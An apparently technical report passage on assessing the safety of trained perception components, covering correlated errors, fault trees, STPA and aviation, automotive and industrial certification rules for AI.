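Developers can measure shared errors before they connect the channels. They need recordings of the same scenes from both channels' sensors, and the correct lane position for each scene. They run each channel separately, mark each answer right or wrong using the car's tolerance, and count the scenes with each combination of right and wrong answers. The following results are invented, and each scene is a separate situation.

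| 30,000 scenes | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 29,310 | 390 |
| A wrong | 240 | 60 |

Out of 30,000 scenes, component A is wrong in 300 and component B in 450. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 300 × 450 / 30,000 = 4.5 scenes. Both are wrong in 60, about 13 times as many, and B fails in a fifth of the scenes where A fails.

Researchers often summarise such a table with error consistency, which *LAION-C* (2025) explains as agreement beyond chance, divided by the largest possible agreement beyond chance. In this example it is only 0.15. Because a value so close to zero can look reassuring, a safety engineer should report the joint failures themselves and break them down by condition. If 50 of the 60 occur among 300 scenes with low sun, both channels are wrong in about 17% of those scenes, and adding a third camera is unlikely to solve the problem.

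The correct positions must come from an independent source, such as a precise survey of the road. Examining only the scenes where the channels disagree would save this expense, but in the example it would flag 630 scenes and none of the 60 in which both channels are wrong. Using labels from the annotators who prepared the training data as the reference could also hide some of the 60. Disagreements can still show where each sensor makes up for the other's weaknesses. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses them object by object for camera and lidar detectors.

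Developers can also simulate difficult conditions. Possenti and colleagues have released a toolkit with 94 routines that add faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data at four severity levels. A team could add the same fault to the recordings for both channels and see whether both channels fail. Such tests can reveal a shared weakness early, but they do not measure how often the condition occurs on the road.

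Measurement cannot support claims that two components will fail together extremely rarely. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation between their failures is low enough takes about as much data as testing the pair directly. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, likewise concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. Measurement can support more modest claims. If two channels each fail about once in 1,000 scenes and never fail together in 30,000 representative ones, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that their joint failure probability is below 10⁻⁴. That is a tenfold improvement on a single channel, whereas multiplying the two probabilities, which assumes independence, would give a thousandfold improvement.

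## How component results enter the system safety assessment

A lane detector that fails in one scene out of 10,000 may be good enough for one car but dangerous in another. To decide whether a failure rate is acceptable, engineers first work down from possible accidents to a target for each component. Later, they work back up from the finished component's test results to check whether the whole system meets its safety objective.

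### Down to the component and back up

Aviation has a formal version of this process, which Dalla Corte describes for helicopters. Engineers first list the functions of the whole aircraft and grade what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong, which sets the safety objective for that function. In a preliminary assessment, they check whether a proposed architecture could meet the objectives and divide these among the systems, often with a fault tree. They repeat both steps inside each system until every component has a target. Once the parts exist, they use real failure rates and test results to assess each system and then the whole aircraft. If the results don't meet the objectives, they go back to an earlier step.

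In Dalla Corte's worked example, a network helps helicopter pilots line up with a runway by predicting how far the helicopter will move in the next ten seconds. A filter written in ordinary software blocks any input outside the conditions the developers designed the network for. If the filter blocks good inputs, the pilots lose their guidance, and if it lets bad ones through, the guidance may mislead them. The filter therefore contributes to two branches of the assessment, and making it stricter reduces the risk of misleading guidance but increases the risk of losing guidance.

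To use component results in a system safety assessment, engineers need to know what share of component errors can harm the system. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates this share for automated cars by combining motorway recordings with perception data. It found that only 19.9% of severe perception errors could become vehicle failures, because the rest occur when no other road user is in a dangerous position. The perception component could therefore make about five severe errors for every failure the vehicle is allowed. The calculation assumes that misses are equally likely at all speeds and no more common in dangerous situations than in others.

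### The aircraft braking example

Pai's sign detector example shows each step from a safety objective to the size of a test set. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for "no entry" signs, and the system alerts the pilots as they approach one. The example adapts the assessment in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). Pilots also look for the signs themselves, so a missing alert counts as a minor effect and is capped at 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to the AI component. Pai assumes two signs per flight and halves the allocation to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, which makes sense only if a taxi operation means one encounter with a sign.

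Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. Pai classes the event as a malfunction because the system can miss a sign while every part of it is running. The difference matters to the crew because a warning light can show that the system has stopped working, but no light comes on when the system misses a sign.

The component examines 12 images per encounter. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and must detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. It travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to capture the 12 images, so the camera must supply roughly ten images a second.

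The component confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore fails if the model misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image, and the images are independent, the binomial formula gives

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(12−i), for i from 7 to 12.

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Pai prints the last exponent as n − 1, a misprint for n − i. Pai permits a miss rate of 0.1 per image. The probability of exactly seven misses is then 792 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Eight misses add 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, and the remaining terms add very little. The total is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the 2 × 10⁻⁴ target. The miss rate could rise to about 0.124 before the total reached the target.

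The number of detections required matters as much as the model's accuracy. The table shows the results of the same formula for three thresholds, with a miss rate of 10%. The false-alert figures are for a poor model that reports a sign in 10% of images without one.

| Detections needed out of 12 | Real sign missed | False alert in 12 images without a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3 × 10⁻³ |
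| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 7 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Requiring seven detections would fail to meet the target for missed signs. Requiring five would meet it by a large margin but produce eight times as many false alerts as requiring six. Pai leaves false detections to later work and admits that this makes the current requirements too optimistic.

The size of the test set depends on the gap between the tolerable miss rate, 12.4%, and the permitted one, 10%. Pai allows half of that gap, 1.2 percentage points, as the margin of error in testing. With this margin, Hoeffding's inequality gives a test set of 26,393 independent images. If the model misses the sign in 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%, which still meets the target.

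### When a component misses its target

If the miss rate in tests were 15% instead of 10%, the component would miss a sign in 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, more than three times the target. Its developers could retrain the model or confirm a sign after five detections. The second option would lower the figure to 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ but cause more false alerts.

The system's engineers can also give the sign detector any part of the failure budget that another component doesn't need. They can lower the maximum taxi speed to 20 knots, which would increase the time available for detection from 1.2 to 4.4 seconds because the aircraft would cover less ground while the pilot reacts and brakes. Or they can switch the function off in conditions where the model performs badly.

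Each remedy changes something that another team relied on. A lower taxi speed affects airport traffic, and a new threshold changes the false-alert rate in another branch of the fault tree. The engineers therefore have to recalculate the whole tree, even if the original problem was in one component.

Sometimes no requirement on the model can solve the problem. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) analysed a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a network that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and a flight computer combines the three results. A network may give a wrong answer to a normal image it has never seen, and its developers cannot rule this out in advance. Paul and colleagues therefore require the flight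 computer to announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

This is a sound use of the feedback between levels, but comparing the results cannot catch mistakes that all three networks share. Paul and colleagues describe only one trained network for the system. The computer also announces nothing if two results agree on a wrong position and the third is right.

### If the images are not independent

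The binomial calculation assumes that a miss in one image does not change the chance of a miss in the next. At ten images a second, successive images show almost the same scene, so glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, a miss in one image means a miss in all 12. The component then fails in 10% of encounters, about 2,000 times the calculated figure and 500 times the target.

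Even weak dependence uses up the margin. The following figures come from a beta-binomial model in which the miss rate averages 10% but varies between encounters.

| Correlation between misses | Real sign missed | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | a quarter |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | just below |
| 0.1 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 41 times |
| 0.5 | 7.3 × 10⁻² | 363 times |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 times |

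Pai defends independence by saying that it is used only to set the requirements. This defence is partly valid because the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter is itself a requirement to verify, and a test with real sequences would expose a model that misses whole encounters.

Pai also argues that the requirements meet the target "by construction" because they are derived from it, but this is true only if the assumption behind the derivation holds. A model that overlooks one sign in ten completely, and detects the rest in every image, has the permitted miss rate of 10%. The confirmation step also works as specified, yet the component misses its target by a factor of 500. Pai is right that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and constant failure, but a real model with clustered errors can lie between random errors and constant failure.

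A test of single images would not reveal the problem. Suppose the model misses 10% of images at random in most encounters, but misses the sign in every image in a small share of encounters. That share must stay below about one in 6,700 to meet the target. At that level, the encounters with no detections raise the average miss rate by only 0.014 percentage points, while the test's margin of error is 1.2 points.

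The remedy is to count encounters instead of images. This requires no more encounters, because 26,393 strictly independent images must already come from 26,393 separate encounters. If testers record all 12 images in each encounter, they can count how many signs the component misses. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate per encounter is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ with no missed signs and 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ with one. Both meet the target without assumptions about how the images within an encounter are related. The system team should therefore give suppliers the per-encounter target as well as the per-image target, because otherwise a supplier could satisfy the contract with an unsafe model.

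Dalla Corte sketches a similar conversion for the runway display, in which several unacceptable predictions in a row count as a failure. If the network makes five predictions a second, 4% are unacceptable and the errors are independent, seven unacceptable predictions in a row occur about 3 × 10⁻⁶ times per flight hour. This is below the 10⁻⁵ limit for hardware with an equally severe effect. But the errors may not be independent, because each prediction uses the last 12 seconds of flight data, so two successive inputs share 59 of their 60 samples. Dalla Corte lists correlated errors as a source of uncertainty and recommends analysing them.

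The same problem arises when cars detect objects on the road. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the software loses track of a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If the software misses the car in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in a given run of 14 images is 10⁻¹⁴. If each miss makes the next one 90% likely, the chance is 2.5%. In simulations for *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps in detection had a much greater effect on collisions than their overall frequency. A car could avoid a collision despite a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough.

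Engineers can account for dependence between errors in several ways. Salay and colleagues link single-image errors to sequences with a separate formula for each condition. For example, they treat the errors that rain causes in successive images as independent, given that it is raining. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) deliberately assumes a lower detection probability to allow for correlation over time. Both methods need recordings of real sequences to justify their assumptions. With enough recordings, it is simpler to count failed encounters.

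### Accidents in which no component fails

Some critics reject component failure as the starting point, so better statistics would not satisfy them. Leveson argues in *STPA Handbook* that accidents can also result from unsafe interactions between components, even when none of them has failed. Thomas (2017), in *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, gives the example of an Airbus A320 that landed in unusual conditions. Software kept the thrust reversers, which help an aircraft stop, locked until its checks indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The checks involved a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and a wheel speed of 72 knots. The reversers did not deploy until nine seconds after touchdown, and the pilots could not override the software. The aircraft ran off the runway and caught fire.

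A more reliable computer would still have kept the reversers locked. This is the critics' strongest case, because a fault tree built from component failures would assign no probability to the accident. In *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, Leveson criticises writing safety requirements as reliability figures. One example limits unintended braking of all wheels late in the take-off run to 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. A software designer cannot tell from that figure which situations could make the brake controller issue the wrong command. According to slides from AVIATE (2024), conventional methods evaluate components separately and combine the results later, which can miss interactions between them.

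The alternative is system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which treats safety as a problem of control. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts it to controllers that learn by trial and error, describes five steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each process, with the commands and the feedback.
3. Find the commands that would be unsafe in some situation.
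4. Work out why a controller might give them.
5. Write requirements that prevent this.

In the third step, analysts consider four possibilities for each command. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), these are a missing command, an unsafe one, one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and one that lasts too long or too short a time. Applied to the aircraft braking example, they uncover problems that the miss rate leaves out:

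| Unsafe control action | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| No alert | The network has the sign in view but misses it in seven images |
| Unnecessary alert | The network correctly detects a sign that applies to another taxiway, and the crew brakes |
| Late alert | A parked vehicle hides the sign until the aircraft is 50 metres away, too close to stop |
| Alert ends too soon | The sign leaves the camera's view during a turn, and the crew thinks the danger has passed |

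Only the first row involves an error by the model. In the third row, the model may detect the sign in every image that shows it, but the aircraft needs 66 metres to stop. More training data would not help, so the analysis would lead to a requirement on speed or on where airports place signs.

STPA also gives analysts reason to question the target itself. A missing alert counts as minor because pilots look for the signs themselves. If they come to rely on the alert and look less carefully, each missed sign becomes more dangerous, even though the model's miss rate is the same. The fault tree's numbers would still be correct, but they would rest on an outdated assumption about how the crew behaves.

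Defenders of the numerical approach can reasonably reply that a sign detector will miss some signs, so engineers have to decide how many misses are acceptable. STPA can show that a missing alert is unsafe, but it provides no way to choose between miss rates of 10% and 1%. Part of the criticism also applies less to AI components than to older electronics, because Pai already counts a wrong answer as a failure even when nothing has broken, so the fault tree covers many accidents in which no part broke.

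The evidence that STPA finds more hazards is limited. A report from MIT used STPA to rework the wheel-brake example from aviation's safety-assessment guideline. According to its conclusion, which appears in the mailing-list discussion *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, STPA identified hazards that the guideline's process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. In the same discussion, Ladkin (2014) warned against generalising too far from one reworked example, but agreed that engineers had to do better than the traditional methods. Analysts who rework a published example can also see what the first team left out, so a fairer test would give two teams the same new system.

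### A combined framework

Abbaspour and colleagues (2026) propose that developers combine the car industry's standards for malfunctions, performance insufficiencies and AI. They illustrate this with the hands-off driving feature that mistakes an ordinary road for a nearby motorway. Developers first use STPA or a fault tree to identify how such a mistake could become dangerous. They then write measurable requirements for the AI component, test it, and compare the resulting risk with a limit for the whole car. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirements, for example by keeping the feature active only at a confidence of at least 0.85 instead of 0.80.

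It is sensible to use STPA first to find the dangerous situations, then statistics to check whether they are rare enough. The example's figures show why somebody must check the links between levels. One requirement asks the component to classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time. Another allows one wrong classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, the first would permit 1,800 errors in that period, so only the second has any effect.

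The link between component errors and the safety limit for the whole car is also incomplete. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, but the example limits the car to one undesired event per million kilometres. At most one error in 1,000 may therefore lead to such an event. Abbaspour and colleagues present their requirements as a proof of concept and do not estimate what share of errors would do so. A real project would need to measure this share, since a driver who has just let go of the wheel in response to a prompt may not correct the error in time.

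### What the teams must tell each other

A component team and a system team often work for different companies, and each holds information that the other needs.

| Information | From the system team | From the component team |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | Which wrong, missing or late outputs are dangerous | How the component can produce them, and new ones that tests reveal |
| Rates | A limit for each failure mode, per encounter or per hour | The measured rate, the number of independent situations and the confidence level |
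| Assumptions | Camera position, image processing and checks on the output | What must be true for the test results to apply |
| Operating conditions | Where and when people will use the system, and how common each condition is | Results for each condition, and which conditions remain untested |
| Detection times | How long the system can tolerate a wrong output | How long errors last, and how soon a monitor reports them |

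A system safety assessment can use a rate only if its unit is stated. The sign detector's limits are 0.1 per image and 2 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, and confusing them would change the requirement 500-fold. A score that developers use for training may have no useful unit. For example, the network in the runway alignment study has a single score, which adds the squared error in position to the squared error in heading. The score was four to six times worse at night than in other conditions, which is a useful warning, but a system engineer cannot convert it into a probability of leaving the runway.

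Times need the same care. The flight computer in that study reports a disagreement after ten cycles, but the requirement does not define the length of a cycle. If a cycle lasted one second, which is the interval between images in the training data, an aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second would travel 300 metres before the report and, with a heading error of two degrees, drift about ten metres sideways. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) avoids this ambiguity for object detectors by counting an error as persistent if it appears in at least 10 of 15 consecutive images, a window chosen to cover half a second of reaction time at 30 images a second.

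Assumptions are the easiest thing to lose when component results pass into the system safety assessment. Paul and colleagues require the same image processing in development, testing and use, and leave its verification to the team responsible for the cameras. But the training images all came from a simulated camera on the right wing, while the proposed aircraft also has cameras on the nose and the left wing. The mismatch is harmless here because the design is hypothetical and borrows an existing network. In a real project, the network and camera teams could both describe their data as "runway camera images" and discover the difference only when the aircraft steered towards the wrong side of the centreline.

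## What aviation, automotive and industrial rules require

Regulations set how safe an aircraft or a car must be, and standards and guidance describe ways to show that it meets that level. Engineers analysing an AI component mostly follow standards and guidance, which are not law, and a company can usually use another method if the regulator agrees. Many of the documents written specifically for trained models are still drafts.

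### Aviation's safety assessment

US regulations require aircraft designers to show that equipment performs its intended function and that they have reduced the effects of failures to an acceptable level. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects these regulations to be adequate for trained models that no longer learn. It does not expect the existing guidance for software and complex chips to be adequate, because engineers cannot trace a neural network's weights back to requirements.

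The usual way to comply is to follow two industry guidelines, ARP4754B for developing aircraft systems and ARP4761A for assessing their safety. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) lists the analyses in ARP4761A, which dates from December 2023. These analyses follow the sequence Dalla Corte describes for helicopters: a hazard assessment in the concept phase, a preliminary assessment of the architecture, which also sets the DALs, and a final assessment of the finished systems and aircraft. Neither guideline is law, and SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), issued in June, also contains only recommendations.

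The FAA considers FMEA difficult for AI because engineers may not be able to identify a model's anomalous behaviour in advance. It suggests extensive stress testing of the component, followed by failure tests of the system and the aircraft. This would move part of the analysis to after the component is built, when changes cost more. Defining failure modes by the output avoids part of this problem.

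### The draft standard for machine learning

SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish aviation standards in America and Europe, are jointly writing a standard for trained models, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It applies to a "machine learning constituent", which is the model and the data processing it needs, in software or hardware, and is nearly the same as an AI component.

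SAE International & EUROCAE's August 2025 draft covers only models that are trained offline on examples with known answers and stay fixed in use. The highest development assurance level (DAL) it covers is C, the middle of five, which broadly corresponds to failures with a major but not hazardous effect. Developers must assess the hazards first and cannot use the standard if the result is DAL A or B.

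The development process is W-shaped. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), the first V covers design and validation, and the second covers implementation and verification on the target hardware. If quantization changes the model's behavior, engineers should find this during the second V. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers cannot check this on the software or the chip alone, so they have to compare the deployed model with the trained one after integrating the two parts.

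The draft treats sensors, graphics processors and memories as hardware that fails at random, so the assessment assigns them failure rates. This works for particle strikes, but less well for defects that appear late and depend on the data, like those in ByteDance's GPUs. Developers still need DO-254, the existing guidance for aircraft electronics, to address design mistakes in a chip.

The committee had hoped to publish ED-324 in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027, so the first companies to apply the standard may have no official examples to follow.

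### What EASA asks for

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but it applies to aviation mainly through aviation's own rules, which the European regulator EASA drafts. EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, with general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025) gave 2026 as the planned year in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*. So European aviation does not yet have binding requirements written specifically for AI components.

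EASA fills the gap with concept papers, which EASA already applies to individual projects through special conditions. In *Concept Paper Issue 2*, from March 2024, EASA gives the most detailed official account of how a component's test results should enter a safety assessment. Slightly condensed, its suggested procedure is:

1. Describe the model's inputs and outputs and the conventional processing around it.
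2. List the failure modes of the AI component.
3. Choose performance metrics, and the thresholds that the safety objectives require.
4. Convert the metrics into a probability for each failure mode.
5. Add a margin for worse performance on new data, and recalculate.
6. Work out how later processing changes those probabilities.
7. Find the conditions in which errors are largest, and restrict the use or change the design.
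8. Derive the safety requirements.

Much the same steps apply to Pai's sign detector, where the later processing is the vote over 12 images. If the margin in step 5 is too large to meet the objective, developers can constrain the training more tightly or change the system's architecture.

When a safety assessment is quantitative, the metrics must give a conservative estimate of how often each failure mode will occur. EASA acknowledges that connecting probability in machine learning with safety analysis is difficult and needs more research. It also warns that the usual error bounds are averages over all inputs. A system can therefore meet such a bound and still fail often in particular conditions, such as driving into low sun.

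Under EASA's approach, engineers must account for uncertainty from sensor noise and unreliable labels in the numerical assessment. Uncertainty from gaps in the training data falls under the rules for the development process, and engineers should find and fill those gaps during that process. This is reasonable, since nobody can assign a probability to a gap they have not noticed. But if engineers miss a gap, the calculated failure probability will be too low, and they will not be able to detect the error from the calculation.

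EASA initially accepts no AI component that contains DAL A or B items. It also forbids lowering the assurance level of any item inside an AI component. In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes assign a part a lower level because an independent part backs it up, but a developer cannot use this method to avoid EASA's restriction on AI components. Bezzecchi and colleagues read EASA's rule as requiring the full rigour of the assigned level, even if the model is a small part of a larger system.

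Backups still need their own supporting evidence. If the safety case depends on two items being independent, EASA suggests checking that their errors are uncorrelated.

The European papers do not fully match the draft standard. For air traffic control systems, the draft covers software up to assurance level 2, but EASA's paper excludes levels 1 and 2 for now. So a supplier could follow the draft completely and still have a product that EASA would not accept.

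On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems whose human user may be remote or absent. It is still a proposal, and EASA says it is the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

### The FAA and the Collins cruise-level function

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. A company proposes a function, then agrees with the FAA in an "issue paper" on what evidence will show compliance. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policy of any kind at the end of September 2026.

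The best-documented case is the Collins Aerospace cruise-altitude network. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the company chose it because a failure would matter little. It is DAL D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that covers this use of a neural network under several of its equipment standards. The network is a small part of the software, but this did not reduce the usual assurance requirements.

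Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that "the goal was to test the certification path itself" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The work with the FAA took more than a year. It showed that a trained model can pass the existing certification process, but the case was about as easy as such a case can be, because an older algorithm already defines the right answer.

For other projects, the FAA has told companies that it wants evidence about properties of the deployed model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on the development process instead of the finished model. EASA needs the standard in time for its rulemaking and wants it to keep covering air traffic systems as well as aircraft.

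The FAA's objection has some merit, because good documentation of the training process is little help in determining whether a model misses one sign in ten or one in a hundred. But tests of the finished model only measure its performance on the cases in the test data, so a sound assessment needs both testing and a review of the development process, including how developers collected the test data.

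Companies that sell in both the US and Europe may have to produce two sets of evidence unless the FAA and EASA align their approaches. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agencies agreed in June 2026 to hold regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation. These reviews could bring the approaches closer, but they are not yet a common means of compliance.

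### Road vehicles

The law for cars depends on the country. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule requires them to use ISO 26262. Countries that apply UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, approve these systems only if the manufacturer has done a safety analysis that the authority can inspect. The regulation mentions FMEA, fault trees and STPA as possible methods, and the manufacturer can choose which to use.

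Three ISO documents each cover part of the detailed work. None is law in itself, but courts and customers may judge good practice by them.

| Document | What it covers | Main analyses, in order |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in hardware and software | Hazard analysis in the concept phase; FMEA, fault trees and analysis of shared causes during design; hardware metrics before release |
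| ISO 21448 (2022) | Insufficient performance or specification, and foreseeable misuse | Hazards in the concept phase; triggering conditions during design; tests in known scenarios and a search for unknown ones |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components in vehicles | Safety requirements for the component; analysis of the data and the model during development; an argument that the evidence is sufficient; monitoring in use |

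For a lane detector, the team that applies ISO 26262 handles faults caused by particle strikes, and the team that applies ISO 21448 handles failures to detect a faded line in low sun. The model's developers then use ISO/PAS 8800 alongside both standards to turn the resulting requirements into data, training and tests.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO uses to publish before a full standard is ready. ISO must turn such a document into a standard or withdraw it within six years. The main question ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open is how much evidence is enough. Two companies can both follow it, set different miss rates for the same kind of lane detector, and each have an argument for their figure.

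### Industrial equipment

Under IEC 61508, engineers in factories and process plants first analyse the hazards, then give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. During design they calculate the rate of dangerous hardware failures, usually with a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). For a function that works continuously, SIL 2 corresponds to a rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. For software, developers instead choose methods from tables that the standard recommends for each level.

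The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 predates today's trained models and barely covers them. Its tables mark artificial intelligence for correcting faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. This entry applies only to software that repairs its own faults, and a developer may still use a method with that mark after justifying the choice, so it is not a ban on AI, although people sometimes quote it as one.

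ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, contains no requirements, but it sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but developers can compensate with additional measures. For Class III, no known set of measures is enough. The report also classifies AI by what it is used for. A network that stops a robot arm when somebody steps too close is part of the safety function, whereas one that plans efficient movements may need little safety evidence if a separate conventional system can always stop the arm.

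The draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn this into requirements, with further parts for guidance and examples. Until it is finished, a manufacturer who wants to use a trained model in a safety function has to agree with an assessor on what evidence is needed.

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation, which is binding law, will require an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving" through machine learning. The wording plainly covers a model that keeps learning in the factory, but it is less clear whether it covers one that was trained earlier and no longer changes.

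### Three points of comparison

| | Number for the trained model | Criticality open to AI | After a change of model or chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 2 | Conservative probability per failure mode, if the assessment is quantitative | No DAL A or B items | Impact analysis decides what to repeat |
| Draft ED-324/ARP6983 | Performance thresholds, but no random failure rate | Up to DAL C | Verification on the new target hardware |
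| FAA | Expected error and confidence, agreed for each project | Starts low; Collins is DAL D | Safety assurance for every new version |
| Road vehicles | Derived by the developer | No general ceiling | Impact analysis |
| Industrial equipment | No general method | Depends on the technology and its use | Impact analysis, then a return to the affected phase |

No sector sets one fixed numerical target for trained models. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles come closest, suggesting a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but that limit covers the whole vehicle. A camera that takes 25 pictures a second produces 90,000 an hour. If every misread picture caused a death, the model could misread only about one in a trillion and still meet the limit, which nobody could achieve or test. A usable target therefore depends on what share of the model's errors the rest of the vehicle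 keeps from causing deaths, and the rules leave that calculation to the manufacturer.

Driverless taxis already depend on trained models to detect pedestrians, and a missed pedestrian can be fatal. European aviation guidance would not accept a trained model in a comparable role, partly because an aircraft in flight cannot stop when its model's output is uncertain, as a car often can. The car industry has accepted a different kind of argument, but it has not shown that its models reach a reliability that aviation's could not. Aviation research does address higher levels of criticality, including an FAA-published report in which Paul and colleagues work through their runway alignment system, but this research does not constitute approval.

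The rules in all the sectors call for new analysis after a change, but none specify how much. Under EASA's guidance, approval does not carry over automatically when the chip or the software platform changes. In practice, a new chip requires new hardware failure rates, new timing tests and a comparison of the model's outputs on the old and new hardware. A retrained model needs new error rates and masking measurements.

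AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, asked in 2020 how much retraining a change of sensor or network structure should require. Six years later, regulators still decide this case by case. The FAA acknowledges that having to assure each version limits how often companies can update, and calls for assurance methods proportionate to the change. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby told the panel described by Evans that he would like to make periodic updates without full recertification, but that regulators and industry have not yet defined how to do this.

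### Caution and flexibility

EASA says it limits criticality because there is little experience with the guidance so far and some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels have no accepted method yet. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference, adds that a model's behaviour is hard to describe fully through requirements, that it can be sensitive to changes in its surroundings, and that people may trust it too much or too little. The limits of statistical testing also support EASA's caution.

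In *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, the Aerospace Industries Association argues that regulators should judge a model by its role in the whole system instead of regulating the model itself. It also argues that AI should face no stricter safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk, and that regulators should accept each other's findings.

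The two sides disagree more about evidence than about risk. EASA's stated aim is for AI to bring no more risk than an equivalent traditional system. However, EASA may ask for a failure probability for a trained model at DAL C, although a conventional program at that level does not need one. A manufacturer can fairly call that an extra burden. The burden seems justified for a camera-based model, because the system engineers need its error rate. It is harder to justify for a small network that engineers can compare with an existing algorithm over its whole input range.

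A ceiling based on lack of experience can perpetuate itself, since nobody gains experience above it. The FAA would address this by starting with experimental aircraft and small drones. For a small drone, it considers that DAL D may be appropriate even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. Companies could then collect data on serious failures where few people are at risk, though the camera on a drone flying low over fields records little of what an airliner's camera would record on a wet runway at night.
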